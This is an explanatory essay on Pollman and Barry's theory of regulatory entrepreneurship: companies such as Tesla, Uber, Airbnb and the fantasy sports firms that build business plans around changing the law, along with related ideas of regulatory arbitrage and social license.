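# Regulatory Entrepreneurship: Pollman and Barry's Theory of Companies That Plan to Change the Law

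## What regulatory entrepreneurship is, and how it differs from lobbying and regulatory arbitrage

Regulatory entrepreneurship means going into a business that current law forbids, hampers or leaves in doubt, with a plan to get the law changed. The law professors Elizabeth Pollman, then at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Jordan Barry, then at the University of San Diego, named it in a March 2017 article in the *Southern California Law Review*. At the time, several of the most valuable young companies in the United States, including the ride-hailing company Uber and the home-rental site Airbnb, were operating in legal gray areas, where lawyers could argue either way about whether existing law forbade the business.

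Pollman and Barry (2017), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, use the term for the pursuit of any business in which "changing the law is a significant part of the business plan." In the draft of March 2016, Barry and Pollman (2016), in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, had written of "entering" such a business. The later wording is the more generous, since it leaves room for a company that adopts the plan only after it has started, as the courier company Federal Express did in the 1970s. (The authors' names stand in the opposite order on the draft. Its figures date from 2015 and early 2016, and its wording may differ from the printed text in other places too.)

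Every company has legal issues, but a regulatory entrepreneur has one at the core of its business. Barry and Pollman describe three forms this issue can take. The company may face real uncertainty about how the law will apply to a main part of its operations, as Uber did when it put private drivers in competition with licensed taxis. It may need rules that do not exist yet. Hyperloop Technologies, which hoped to send passengers through vacuum tubes at over 700 miles an hour, needed rights of way through cities and a transport law suited to a technology that had not yet been built. Or a legal restriction may prevent the business from operating in the long term, as it did for the electric car maker Tesla in many states. Barry and Pollman do not use these forms to classify companies, and one company can face more than one of them.

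The article presents its typology in three separate places rather than in a single table. It covers these legal problems, the tactics companies use, and the conditions that favor the strategy. The tactics range from exploiting gray areas, growing rapidly and mobilizing users to conventional lobbying. The conditions fall into three groups, which concern the business, the law, and the company's age and standing.

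Companies have taken part in American politics since at least the 1800s. Barry and Pollman cite a count by the political scientist Lee Drutman, who found that corporations and business associations spent $2.57 billion on lobbying in 2012, 78 percent of all lobbying spending that year. But most of this activity protects a business that is already legal and profitable. American car makers, for example, lobbied for decades against stricter fuel-efficiency rules, but they were not founded on a plan to repeal laws that made car production illegal. Banks come closer to regulatory entrepreneurship. They once had to stay within particular geographic areas, and profitable banks kept challenging those limits until they were lifted. Legal change helped them grow, but it was not a core part of their plan when they entered banking.

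The methods often differ too. Accounts of corporate influence usually describe quiet access to officials, whereas regulatory entrepreneurs have become known for making an issue as public as they can. The definition depends on a company's business plan, however, and does not require publicity. Tesla, which Barry and Pollman use to explain the concept, relied a good deal on hired lobbyists.

### Tesla and the dealer laws

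Many American states forbid car manufacturers to sell directly to the public, requiring them to use independent dealers and making it hard to drop a dealer, even one that gives poor service. States passed these laws to protect dealers, and by 2016 the laws had lasted more than fifty years, despite several attempts by the large car companies to cut them back.

Tesla was founded in 2003, and its founders decided at the start that it had to sell directly to customers because they thought dealers had little incentive to sell electric cars. A salesperson has to spend time learning about electric cars and needs longer to sell one. Servicing is a major part of a dealership's business, and electric cars do not need the kind of dealer servicing that gasoline cars do. Many dealers who stocked both steered customers toward gasoline cars. So Tesla began with a sales model that was illegal in much of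 its home market. In the documents for its stock market listing, it warned investors in guarded language that it would have to persuade regulators, as well as customers and suppliers, that its business model was valid.

In Texas, Tesla spent more than half a million dollars a year on lobbyists. It hired Mike Toomey, a trusted adviser to Governor Rick Perry; a former deputy legislative director for Perry; and the brother of a sitting state lawmaker. It also held receptions for legislative staff and assembled a coalition of lawmakers and business groups. The car dealers who opposed Tesla, together with their employees, had already given more than $15 million to state and local candidates in the 2011–2012 election cycle, compared with $500 from Tesla.

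Elsewhere Tesla got new statutes that in practice covered only Tesla. New Jersey's 2015 law allowed up to four Tesla dealerships and applied only to makers of zero-emission vehicles that the state had licensed before 2014. Washington used the same kind of cutoff date but set no limit on the number of stores. Elio Motors, which planned a $6,800 car that would get 84 miles per gallon on the highway, could not have used either law. When Elio lobbied for permission to sell directly, the bills it backed left out Tesla. Barry and Pollman take this as evidence that a company will fight only for the reform it needs.

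Pollman and Barry also emphasize that Tesla got further against the dealers than Ford, a company then worth more than twice as much. But according to the Wikipedia article *Direct-to-consumer automobile selling in the United States*, Tesla has argued that the franchise laws do not apply to it because it never had franchised dealers. Ford could not make that argument, so some of Tesla's success may reflect a better legal position rather than a better political strategy.

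In 2016 Pollman and Barry thought that Tesla was "slowly winning most of its fights." The legal scholar Daniel Crane was more confident, telling Pew Charitable Trusts (2015) that Tesla would eventually win, in the same year that West Virginia banned manufacturers from running dealerships. The record since then supports Pollman and Barry's more cautious view. *State Laws on Direct Sales*, a 2021 survey by Kristy Hartman and Laura Shields for the National Conference of State Legislatures, counted at least 17 states that expressly banned direct sales and at least 18 that expressly allowed them. Fortune (2021) reported that Tesla could both sell and service its cars freely in only about a dozen states. Delaware's supreme court then ruled for the company, as Loveday (2023) reported in *State Supreme Court Reverses Ban On Tesla Store Sales*. In Wisconsin, according to Pulley (2025), Tesla was still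 challenging a ban nearly 35 years old while its chief executive, Elon Musk, spent millions on an election for a seat on the court that might decide the case.

By 2026, more than 20 states let electric car makers sell directly to customers, and others allowed it for one manufacturer or a narrow group, according to the law firm Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles*. Other companies now object to the exceptions made for Tesla. Rivian, a younger electric car maker, sued Ohio in August 2025 over a law that lets only Tesla sell directly. Washington has since widened its own exception slightly. A company qualifies if it is incorporated in the United States, makes only electric vehicles, has never had a franchised dealer, had a service facility in the state by January 1, 2026, and had 300 of its vehicles registered there before 2026. Manufacturers and dealers negotiated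 these terms in private, at least partly to head off a ballot initiative that could have gone further. Rivian obtained its Washington dealer license in September, according to *Rivian Can Officially Sell Direct in Washington State* (Castillo, 2026).

Texas still has the ban that Tesla set out to change, despite the lobbyists it hired. On September 4, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the ban in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston*, in an opinion by Higginbotham (2026), rejecting a constitutional challenge by Lucid, another electric car maker. Lucid may show its cars in a "studio" in Plano but may not sell them there. Even where a company wins a change in the law, opponents can try to reverse it. Amendment's *S4750 New Jersey*, an entry on a bill-tracking site, records a bill of October 5, 2026, that would repeal the New Jersey law and also prohibit showrooms like Lucid's.

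### The edges of the definition

Barry and Pollman apply the concept to a line of business rather than a whole firm. Google's self-driving car project was regulatory entrepreneurship because it needed new state laws, even though the company already had a plainly legal and very profitable search engine and did not depend on the cars to survive. Pollman repeated in a 2023 interview with The Regulatory Review, *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, that the concept is not limited to startups, although well-funded startups with mass appeal have advantages at it.

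The change in the law also need not be formal. If a regulator credibly commits to not enforcing a rule, the company has what it needs, just as if the legislature had amended the rule. Something close to this happened in Arizona, where Tesla gained the right to sell through a favorable ruling on how existing law applied, with no change to the text of the statute. The commitment must be credible because a regulator can usually resume enforcement more easily than a legislature can pass a new statute.

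Pollman and Barry concede that the boundary is a matter of degree. They ask when changing the law becomes "important enough" to a business plan but give no threshold. Tesla clearly qualifies as a regulatory entrepreneur and the banks clearly do not. For companies in between, the label depends on what the founders intended, which outsiders often have to infer from securities filings, hiring and conduct. The concept is therefore more useful for identifying a pattern than for measuring how common it is.

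### Working around the law instead of changing it

A company that dislikes a law can also turn to regulatory arbitrage, which means structuring an activity to benefit from gaps or differences in existing laws without trying to change them. Barry and Pollman discussed it in one footnote. Pollman (2019) returned to it at length in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* and, following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, distinguished two kinds.

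Jurisdictional arbitrage exploits differences between the laws of different places. The founders of Kazaa, a music-sharing service, faced litigation in the Netherlands and sold the application to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Similarly, because New Mexico banned Tesla from selling or repairing cars without a dealer, the company opened a shop in partnership with a Native American tribe, where the state law did not apply. Categorical arbitrage exploits differences between legal labels, often within one place. Pandora, an internet radio company, bought a broadcast radio station so that it would count as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

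Gaps and differences of this sort exist everywhere, and Pollman asks why companies do not exploit more of them. The starting point is an article of 2010 by the law professor Victor Fleischer, whose basic condition is simple. Restructuring a deal makes sense so long as the saving in regulatory costs exceeds the increase in transaction costs. A company might govern itself most efficiently if it incorporated in Delaware, for example, but choose Bermuda for the lower tax. Fleischer lists five constraints on such planning:

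- legal rules against avoidance, such as tests of a deal's economic substance;
- transaction costs, including the costs of bargaining and monitoring;
- professional constraints, since lawyers have reputations to protect;
- ethical constraints on the advice they give;
- political constraints, since a company may need officials' goodwill to get a complex deal approved.

Fleischer himself thinks that the professional and ethical constraints may be almost trivial in practice.

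Pollman adds three more. One is social license, the public's acceptance of a business, which a company can lose even while it obeys the law. Another is bundling. A place's laws come as a package, along with its workers, its investors and its appeal to executives as somewhere to live, so a company cannot always take only the law it likes. California has high taxes and costs, yet technology companies cluster there for its talent, its capital and an employment law that lets workers move easily between firms. Amazon invited cities across the country to bid for its second headquarters, then chose the areas around Washington and New York, two of the most expensive options.

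Pollman's other example of bundling, Facebook, is harder to interpret. The company had managed the data of 1.5 billion users from Ireland, where corporate taxes were low. Before strict European privacy rules took effect, it changed its terms so that its American headquarters, under looser privacy law, would handle the data instead. Pollman sees this as a privacy law limiting a tax strategy, but it also shows that a company can loosen a bundle by rewriting a contract. Pollman gives no figure for what the move cost Facebook in tax.

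The remaining constraint on regulatory arbitrage is the existence of alternative strategies, including regulatory entrepreneurship. Sometimes arbitrage gets a company only part of what it wants, and changing the law might get it more. Uber "arbitraged" employment law, in Pollman's phrase, and at the same time set out to "entrepreneur" transport law.

Uber classified its drivers as independent contractors, avoiding costs that labor, tax, and other laws impose on companies with employees. It could do this under existing law because it had at least a credible argument that drivers fit the category. The strategy still led to lawsuits and settlements, and New York City reduced the savings by setting a minimum wage for drivers that raised their pay by about 23 percent on average.

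Transport law had no such category. The rules differed from city to city but were generally prohibitive, and a company that operated only in the few places with favorable rules would have stayed small. Uber's value depended on the size of its network, and its investors expected global growth, so it had to get the rules changed. Bird, which rents out electric scooters, similarly launched in cities whose laws either didn't address its business or were unfavorable to it, then lobbied and rallied its riders when officials objected.

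The distinction is therefore between strategies, and a single company may use different strategies for different laws. On Pollman's account, the choice depends on whether the law leaves a gap that the business can use at the scale it needs.

### Social license and Uber in London

Social license is the idea that a business exists by permission of the communities around it and keeps that permission by behaving in a way they can trust. The concept comes from sociology and business ethics, and the law professor Hillary Sale brought it into business law. Pollman's main evidence for it is the dispute over Uber's permission to operate in London.

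Uber strained that permission in 2017. Users organized a boycott after Uber kept serving a New York airport during a taxi drivers' protest. A former engineer described a culture of sexual harassment at the company. Reporters revealed Greyball, a software tool that identified officials who posed as passengers to gather evidence. It showed them a fake version of the app and blocked them from booking rides. In September Transport for London, the city's transport authority, refused Uber a new operator's license because it did not consider the company "fit and proper" to hold one. The authority cited Greyball, which parts of the company had used to evade enforcement in other jurisdictions, and, separately, a lack of corporate responsibility on matters related to public safety.

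Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, published an apology to Londoners. In 2018 the company won its license back on appeal, after agreeing to bring in new local leadership, set up systems for reporting alleged crimes, share traffic data and have an independent board oversee its British business. The court gave the license a shorter term than usual and told Uber it had to prove it could be trusted.

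Pollman's framing overstates how strongly the episode shows that *arbitrage* causes a company to lose its social license. Transport for London based its decision on evasion of enforcement and on safety, not on the status of Uber's drivers. Those grounds have more to do with Uber's campaign against transport rules, and with its general conduct, than with its choice of legal category. Pollman partly allows for this by saying that the risk is greatest when a company combines aggressive arbitrage with other breaches of public norms.

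In Oxford Law Blogs' *Two Comments on Elizabeth Pollman’s 'Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits'*, Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, first objected to the assumption that arbitrage is a problem. The European Union's internal market rests in part on the idea that businesses may choose the member state whose law suits them best. Within a single country, companies choose among legal forms and accounting rules, because one set of rules does not fit every firm. Without any such choice, the state would have a monopoly on law. Enriques sees no reason to trust that monopoly more than a private one. He extends the point even to taxation, where a government that no company could escape might set ruinous rates or punish industries it disliked. Enriques acknowledges that not every instance of arbitrage is good, but his argument means that constraining arbitrage does not automatically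 benefit the public.

In the reply, Enriques also questions how social license works. Uber lost its license in London, but evidence on whether it lost customers is hard to find. Pollman cites a news report of a study that found Uber's growth slowed after its year of scandal, to the advantage of its rival Lyft, but that finding cannot separate the effect of arbitrage from that of Greyball or the harassment revelations. Enriques expects misconduct to hurt profits directly when it harms users, and less reliably when it harms drivers or competitors. Even unhappy users need a rival to switch to, so for a dominant company the real sanction is the fear that they will turn to politics. If that is right, social license is hard to distinguish from the political constraint already on Fleischer's list, except that it involves a wider public than the officials who approve a deal.

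## The tactics: gray areas, rapid growth and mobilized users

Barry and Pollman describe companies that enter a market while their legal position is doubtful, grow before officials have decided what to do, and call on their customers and workers to defend them when officials act. The order matters because a head start gives a company time to gain users. A ban that few people would have noticed in the first month may anger hundreds of thousands a few years later.

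### Entering first and growing fast

Many regulatory entrepreneurs assume that forgiveness is easier to get than permission. They adopt the most favorable reading of the law they can find and start doing business under it. If a statute read literally forbids the business, the company can argue that lawmakers could not have had in mind a business that did not yet exist. Barry and Pollman think a motivated company can often manufacture a legal gray area with this argument. They do not try to separate companies that knowingly broke the law from those that believed their own reading, since outsiders can rarely tell. They claim that being right about the law was not these companies' main concern at the outset.

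Uber reportedly ignored a cease-and-desist demand from regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In Paris, it kept its UberPop service running after a new law made the service illegal, paid its drivers' fines and continued to advertise on the radio. New York's attorney general complained in a 2014 court filing that Lyft had "simply waltzed into New York" and was going ahead with its launch even though three agencies had told it to stop.

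Yishan Wong, an investor who had run the discussion site Reddit, explained why founders take this risk. If the business is valuable to people and the violation is fairly minor, Wong argued, the worst likely result is that lawsuits destroy the company, and its officers lose little personally except their time. Wong also thought that a popular business usually survives even a gross violation, because legislators amend the law, officials clarify it in the company's favor, or nobody enforces it. That leaves out well-known failures such as the music-sharing service Napster and Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet. Both went bankrupt after losing in court.

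Confusion among regulators can also give companies more time. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen recounted a lawyer's advice that bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security at once. According to the lawyer, agencies would fight over who was in charge of it, and investors could avoid regulation in the meantime.

A company then has to use the time to grow. According to Wong, before anyone could stop Airbnb, established businesses would have to react, officials would have to debate the law, legislators would have to draft, amend and pass new rules, and an agency would have to enforce them. Wong expected Airbnb to be a viable business worldwide before this process was finished. Commentators call this "guerrilla growth," or growing too big to ban.

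Uber was willing to lose money to grow. It normally kept 20 percent of each fare, but in San Francisco and Los Angeles it cut fares by 25 percent without cutting drivers' pay. On a ride that had cost $10, the passenger now paid $7.50 and the driver still got $8. *Wired*'s Marcus Wohlsen saw a political purpose in this, since every new rider would complain if an official tried to take Uber away. A California legislator who sponsored a bill to regulate the company thought it wanted to become "the bully you didn't want to mess with." But low fares also hurt taxis and Lyft, so the losses alone do not prove a political motive.

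### Turning users into a constituency

An app lets a company contact its users directly while a decision is pending. By late 2014, Uber said that nearly half a million riders had signed its petitions, at times at seven signatures a second. When the Illinois legislature passed a restrictive bill, Uber asked riders through the app and by email to sign a petition for a veto, and 25,000 signed in the first hour.

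Uber began organizing supporters in Portland, Oregon, before it had many riders there. A city ordinance was an obstacle to its black-car service, so for one day it delivered free ice cream around the city, which gave it a database of likely sympathizers. Almost 1,700 people signed a petition. Uber later launched its cheaper UberX service there without official approval and threw a party where guests could pose with protest signs or send the mayor a postcard. More than 7,000 people signed a second petition in four hours.

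Companies combine these campaigns with conventional lobbying. After the governor of Illinois vetoed the bill, Uber needed lobbyists to stop legislators from overriding the veto. Uber also hired David Plouffe, a political strategist who compared its customers to campaign volunteers, and Airbnb hired Chris Lehane, a former Washington operative, to run its global policy. Hyperloop Technologies brought in political help early. When its chief technology officer said he could build the system if a co-founder could get him the right of way, the co-founder replied that Jim Messina, who had managed President Obama's 2012 campaign, was on the board.

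Virginia shows how quickly user pressure and lobbying can work together. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its users there the contact details of the official involved, who ordinarily had a low profile. Within a few days, hundreds of angry customers had emailed the official, who worked all weekend to answer them. Uber also hired a team of lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department not to interfere with Uber's drivers. The lobbyists then proposed a temporary permit, which the state granted to both Uber and Lyft several weeks later. Because the emails and the lobbying came at almost the same time, it is unclear which changed the secretary's mind.

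### Uber and the New York cap

By the summer of 2015 Uber was dispatching 25,000 cars in New York, up from fewer than 100 four years earlier. The city had about 13,000 yellow taxis. Mayor Bill de Blasio, citing congestion in Manhattan, backed a bill that would limit Uber's growth to 1 percent during a yearlong city study, according to *NYC strikes Uber deal* (Lemire, 2015).

On July 16 Uber added a "de Blasio" option to its app. Users who chose it always saw a 25-minute wait, along with a link to a petition. In a pop-up message quoted by Digiday, Uber presented this as what its service would look like if the bill passed and encouraged people to email the mayor's office. Uber's spokesman told Quartz that the figure was the company's "rough estimate" of waits after a year under the cap, based on the 25,000 New Yorkers who were using the app for the first time each week. The estimate therefore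 depended on demand continuing to grow quickly, and riders could not check it.

The mayor's office received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber had already offered free rides to passengers who would attend a protest at City Hall, and free T-shirts and sandwiches to passersby who joined in. In its television advertisements, drivers described struggling to find work or pay their mortgages before they joined Uber. The advertisements contrasted them with millionaire owners of taxi medallions, the licenses New York requires for yellow cabs. They also mentioned the taxi industry's donations to the mayor. The campaign stressed Uber's service to minority riders outside Manhattan, who were part of de Blasio's political base. Governor Andrew Cuomo and the city comptroller sided with Uber, as did several celebrities, including the actor Ashton Kutcher, whom Brooklyn Magazine's *Uber Won The Battle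 For New York—for Now* identified as an investor in the company.

The city dropped the cap on July 22, the day before the council was due to vote. It settled for a four-month study, during which Uber could keep growing at its current rate. Uber agreed to hand over far more ride data, and to discuss contributing to public transit and making more cars accessible to disabled passengers. City officials said the deal was close to their original offer, and council staff insisted that the bill would have passed. But Lemire reported that the mayor's position seemed to weaken as the advertisements ran, and that more and more public officials had wanted to delay the vote. Uber made real concessions but avoided the cap, the restriction it cared about most, and Barry and Pollman called the outcome a win "at least for the time being."

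Uber's 2015 victory lasted three years. In August 2018 the council voted 39 to 6 to freeze new ride-hail licenses, Fortune (2018) reported. Uber again warned of worse service and argued that the freeze would not fix the subways or ease congestion. But by then the taxi drivers had the more painful stories. Medallions had lost much of their value, and cab drivers, many of them immigrants like the drivers in Uber's 2015 advertisements, were working harder for less. Six drivers had killed themselves in recent months. Congestion was also harder to dismiss, because about 130,000 for-hire vehicles now had city licenses, according to WLRN (2018). Uber was bigger than in 2015 and still lost, so size alone cannot explain the earlier victory.

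The freeze was originally for a year, but the city kept extending it. In 2023, officials tried to exempt electric cars, but a judge blocked the plan (Streetsblog NYC, 2023). In its *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026), the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission decided against issuing more licenses except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. It counted 103,618 licensed for-hire vehicles, down 14 percent from 120,126 in August 2019.

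Even so, Uber and Lyft together carried out about 22.1 million trips in December 2025, 4.9 percent more than a year before. Uber also passes ride requests to the yellow taxis it once campaigned against, including more than 800,000 requests from Manhattan in one recent month. New York never banned Uber, and its service is now an ordinary part of the city's transport, but the company lost the power to decide how many cars it could put on the road.

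### Airbnb in San Francisco and New York

Airbnb had already helped change San Francisco's rental laws when it faced Proposition F, a November 2015 ballot measure that would have tightened limits on short-term rentals. The company spent $8.4 million on a campaign in which more than 2,000 volunteers knocked on over 285,000 doors. Its television advertisements featured residents who rented out space to pay for a small child's care or to support elderly parents. Supporters of the measure responded with "Save the Moguls," an advertisement that portrayed the typical host as a rich landlord.

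Voters rejected Proposition F by 10 points. Airbnb's side had run more than 120 minutes of television advertising for every minute in favor of the measure, so the result does not show that the volunteers changed the outcome. But the company evidently valued them, because it announced plans to support clubs of hosts and guests in 100 American cities, which would campaign against local restrictions.

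New York, by contrast, adopted Local Law 18 on January 9, 2022, which requires hosts to register with the city. The law also forbids booking platforms from processing payments for unregistered short-term rentals, as the Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement's *Registration Law* explains. A platform can face a fine of $1,500 for each unlawful booking, according to Skift's *New York City Has Approved Only 257 Short-Term Rental Registrations* (2023). Because Airbnb has to refuse these bookings, the city no longer has to track down every illegal host. In a court filing, the city estimated that about 55 percent of Airbnb's New York revenue had come from illegal listings.

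Airbnb sued over what it called a "de facto ban," and a judge dismissed the case in August 2023 (Skift, *NYC Enforcement Boss on Short-Term Rental Law*). Enforcement began the next month. A year later, short-term listings had fallen by more than 80 percent (Lung, 2024, *Airbnb asks NYC to roll back short-term rental law*). The Mayor's Office of Special Enforcement had estimated that the major platforms carried 60,000 illegal listings in 2018. City Limits reported that just over 3,500 hosts had registered by September 2026, 460 of them in the previous year.

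Airbnb has kept trying to change the law. It backed a bill that, according to The Real Deal's *Bill would reopen Airbnb to small homeowners across NYC* (2025), would have let owners of one- and two-family homes rent them to as many as four adult guests while the owners were away. The hotel workers' union, the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council, opposed the bill, and it failed to reach a vote at the council's last meeting of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Airbnb's NYC Comeback Dashed After Bill Easing Restrictions Dies* (2025). The union said in *Airbnb-backed bills fail in City Council* (2025) that Airbnb had spent millions on that year's city elections.

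City leaders then refused to relax the rules for the 2026 soccer World Cup, as Lans (2026) reported in *New York City rejects bid to lift Airbnb restrictions*. On November 30, 2026, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, proposed letting people rent out their primary homes where their leases allow it, with Airbnb collecting hotel taxes, according to EconoTimes' *NYC Keeps Short-Term-Rental Rules as Chesky Seeks Primary-Home Rentals* (2026). Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration rejected the proposal within days, as Chu (2026) reported in *Mamdani's admin shuts down Airbnb CEO's comeback push*.

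Barry and Pollman cite research by the political scientist Martin Gilens on how hard it is to change American law. That inertia helped Airbnb in San Francisco, where the company only had to defeat a proposal. It now works against Airbnb in New York, where the restrictions are already law and the company wants them changed. Local Law 18 also weakened Airbnb politically by removing most of the hosts and guests it might have mobilized in the city.

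### Whether the support is grassroots

Lehane told a San Francisco news conference that home-sharing was "now a movement." Barry and Pollman ask, but do not settle, whether such support can be called grassroots when a company started it from the top as part of its strategy.

The answer depends partly on how much the supporters do. Signing a petition inside an app takes a few seconds, while canvassing a neighborhood takes an evening, so 25,000 signatures in an hour may reflect how easy it was to sign as much as how strongly people felt. Many of Airbnb's hosts depended on the income and had their own reasons to volunteer, whoever organized them.

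The company still chooses which supporters the public sees. Airbnb's advertisements showed individual residents with bills to pay. Corporate entities received 67 percent of New York City's summonses for illegal short-term rentals, according to the Office of Special Enforcement's *New Report Reveals Number of New Yorkers Registered to Host*. Inspectors may well concentrate on large operators, so the summonses may not reflect hosts as a whole, but the figure suggests that the people in the advertisements were only part of the business.

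Legal scholars disagree about the value of this kind of politics. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (*University of Chicago Business Law Review*, 2024) finds that lawbreaking by regulatory entrepreneurs offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback. Abbey Stemler's *Platform Advocacy and the Threat to Deliberative Democracy* (2018) is more pessimistic. The New York emails partly support both views. They accurately showed the mayor that many riders would resent longer waits. But the riders were reacting to a forecast by the company, which stood to gain and had also chosen the timing and the message.

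### DraftKings and FanDuel

DraftKings and FanDuel charged people to enter online contests in which they picked teams of real athletes and won or lost based on how those athletes performed. The companies kept a share of the fees and paid out the rest as prizes. State laws differed, but whether the contests were illegal gambling depended largely on how much the results reflected skill rather than chance. Both companies put growth ahead of profit, offering generous prizes and advertising heavily during sports broadcasts. The industry had barely existed a couple of years before one forecast projected that it would collect $31 billion in entry fees in 2020.

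When politicians began to take notice in the fall of 2015, the companies asked their players for support. FanDuel's chief executive, Nigel Eccles, wrote in an October open letter that more than 145,000 people had signed its petition in two weeks. FanDuel also sought regulation to avoid prohibition, and the letter described plans for a trade association, an outside review of the company's practices, and work with state legislators on protections such as age checks.

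In November, New York's attorney general determined that the contests were illegal and ordered both companies to stop taking entries from New Yorkers. In response, FanDuel accused a politician of taking away a game that hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers loved, and DraftKings said it had over half a million customers in the state. The attorney general did not back down, and in March 2016 both companies agreed to stop taking paid entries there. But that August, New York enacted a statute that classed fantasy contests as games of skill and legalized them under state regulation.

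Opponents sued, arguing that the state constitution prohibits gambling and that the legislature could not avoid the prohibition by relabeling the contests. Lower courts largely agreed, but in *White v. Cuomo* (2022), New York's highest court reversed by four votes to three and upheld the statute. The fantasy companies' victory has outlasted Uber's because they won a law that their opponents then had to try to overturn. Uber's 2015 deal only postponed a vote, which the council was free to hold later.

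A victory of this kind applies in only one state, and the legal status of fantasy sports still varies across the country. In July 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, concluded in a formal opinion that daily fantasy sports violate state law. The opinion does not bind the courts, but it left DraftKings and FanDuel relying on a disputed reading of the law in a state where they had operated for more than a decade.

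## When the strategy works, and whether the public gains

Uber, Airbnb and the fantasy sports companies all had customers who would write to a politician. Many businesses lack such customers, and the politicians whom customers could pressure cannot change some laws. Barry and Pollman ask which businesses, laws and companies suit the strategy. Their answers come largely from the same prominent cases they use as illustrations, so their list explains past results better than it predicts new ones.

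### The business and its users

To grow before officials act, a company must be able to add customers with little extra work for each. A software company can do this because another user costs it almost nothing, but an advertising agency has to tailor its service to every client.

The company must also be able to reach its users and persuade them to act. Pollman and Barry expect this to be easier when users deal with the company often and when it knows where they live, since legislators listen most to their own constituents. Users who depend on the company have more reason to help. Some Uber drivers and Airbnb hosts earned hundreds or thousands of dollars a week through the apps.

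It also matters who the users are. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that American policy is most likely to change when people with high incomes want it to. But wealthy customers attract little sympathy, so a company benefits from also having users of modest means whose stories it can tell. In New York, Uber served high earners who would pay extra for a ride home on a rainy night, people in the outer boroughs who had trouble finding cabs, and drivers who needed the income.

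The most successful platform companies, which earn money by connecting buyers and sellers through their own technology, have all these advantages. Barry and Pollman think this helps explain why regulatory entrepreneurship became so common in the 2010s. But many platforms struggle to keep their users. Once an app has introduced a customer to a hairdresser, the two can arrange the next appointment without it. Uber and Airbnb mostly avoid this problem, because a rider wants whichever driver is nearest and a traveler usually goes somewhere new.

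The electric scooter companies Bird and Lime reached 125 cities and more than 10 million rides within a year of launch, according to *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking*, by the law professor Michael Kang. Despite this growth, they could not make Santa Monica give way, even after they shut down their scooters there and asked riders to email officials and rally outside City Hall. Kang points out that scooters blocked sidewalks and annoyed people who never rode them. Unlike Uber, the companies were not replacing a service that people already disliked, and they had no large workforce of drivers with a stake in the outcome.

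### The law and who enforces it

If the only penalty for breaking a law is a fine, a company can treat it as a business expense until the law changes, as Uber did in Miami and Paris. Prison is a much stronger deterrent, because executives cannot shift a prison sentence onto their investors. Some states make it a felony to run a money-transfer business without a license, and Barry and Pollman report that this has made mobile payment companies more cautious.

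State and local laws are easier to change than national ones. They usually change faster, which matters to a startup that has to win before its money runs out. Political spending also has more effect at the state and local level. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had spent about $30 million, while spending on all federal elections in 2012 came to roughly $7 billion.

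A company can also choose where to challenge the law. DraftKings and FanDuel at one point operated in 45 states and stayed out of the five whose laws seemed unfavorable. When Portland resisted Uber in 2014, the company started service across the river in Vancouver, Washington, and then in several of Portland's suburbs. The mayor complained that Uber had "surrounded us." This tactic is less useful against federal law, because opening in Canada and Mexico would hardly put the same pressure on Congress.

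Angry users are more likely to worry a mayor who faces reelection than a federal judge appointed for life. A slow lawsuit can still help a company, because the company can keep growing while the case is pending.

Napster and Aereo both lost in federal court under national copyright law. The record industry's trade association sued Napster because many of the songs its users exchanged were under copyright. The lawsuit brought Napster publicity and more users, but neither could help it once it lost. Aereo unsuccessfully lobbied Congress and the Federal Communications Commission before and after it lost in the Supreme Court in 2014.

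Sony faced a similar claim over its video recorder, which people used to tape copyrighted broadcasts, and won in the Supreme Court in 1984. It nearly lost, as most of the justices were initially inclined to rule against it even after oral argument. Barry and Pollman count the case as a success for regulatory entrepreneurship, but they describe no political campaign behind it. The case shows that a company can survive a fight over national law if it has a good enough legal argument, but it provides little evidence about how much mobilizing users helps.

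Kang explains such defeats differently, arguing that the strategy works only when the government decides whether to enforce the law. A competitor or copyright owner that can sue on its own behalf has no reason to care how popular the defendant is, and no mayor can stop the lawsuit. Napster, Aereo and Sony each faced private opponents, national law and federal judges, so we cannot tell from their cases which of these mattered most.

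Federal Express won in Congress, which is rarer. It began lobbying hard for air cargo deregulation in 1976 and got its law in 1977. Its largest competitor, Flying Tiger Line, had supported the existing rules but changed sides. That was especially useful because the House aviation subcommittee had killed Federal Express's earlier attempts, and its chair represented the district where Flying Tiger had its headquarters. Federal Express also had the support of Alfred Kahn, who chaired the agency that regulated it. Barry and Pollman treat this combination of allies as luck that a company cannot plan for.

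### The company and its investors

Regulatory entrepreneurs seem to be disproportionately startups. An established company has a profitable business that a change in the law might damage, and a reputation it could lose by operating in a legal gray area. A startup has much less to lose, and its investors are used to waiting for profits. Uber reportedly had operating losses of $470 million on revenue of $410 million while it was becoming the most valuable private startup in the world.

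These investors may not regard legal trouble as a special danger. Marc Andreessen once listed ten risks that could put investors off a startup. They included its founders, technology and even location, but not the law.

Google, the main exception, persuaded four states and Washington, D.C., to allow tests of its self-driving cars on public roads. But Google's founders held special shares that kept outside investors from forcing them to change course. Even so, investors grew uneasy about the cost of such projects, and the company moved this work into a separate subsidiary when it reorganized as Alphabet.

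### Organizing the people a law hurts

Barry and Pollman base their case for a public benefit on a familiar weakness of democratic politics. Some laws have concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, meaning that a few people gain a lot and many lose a little. Suppose a rule earns 1,000 taxi owners $10,000 a year each and costs a million riders $20 a year each. The riders lose $20 million in total and the owners gain only $10 million. The rule may well survive anyway, because the owners will pay for a lobbyist to protect it and few riders would spend an evening at a council meeting to save $20.

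New York's limit on taxis lasted for decades under conditions like these. The number of medallions rose only from roughly 12,000 to 13,000 over about 75 years. Job licensing follows a similar pattern. Fewer than 5 percent of Americans worked in licensed occupations in 1950, and more than 30 percent did by the mid-2010s. Some licenses, such as those for surgeons, plainly protect the public, but Utah required a woman who wanted to braid hair for money to complete nearly two years of school costing $16,000.

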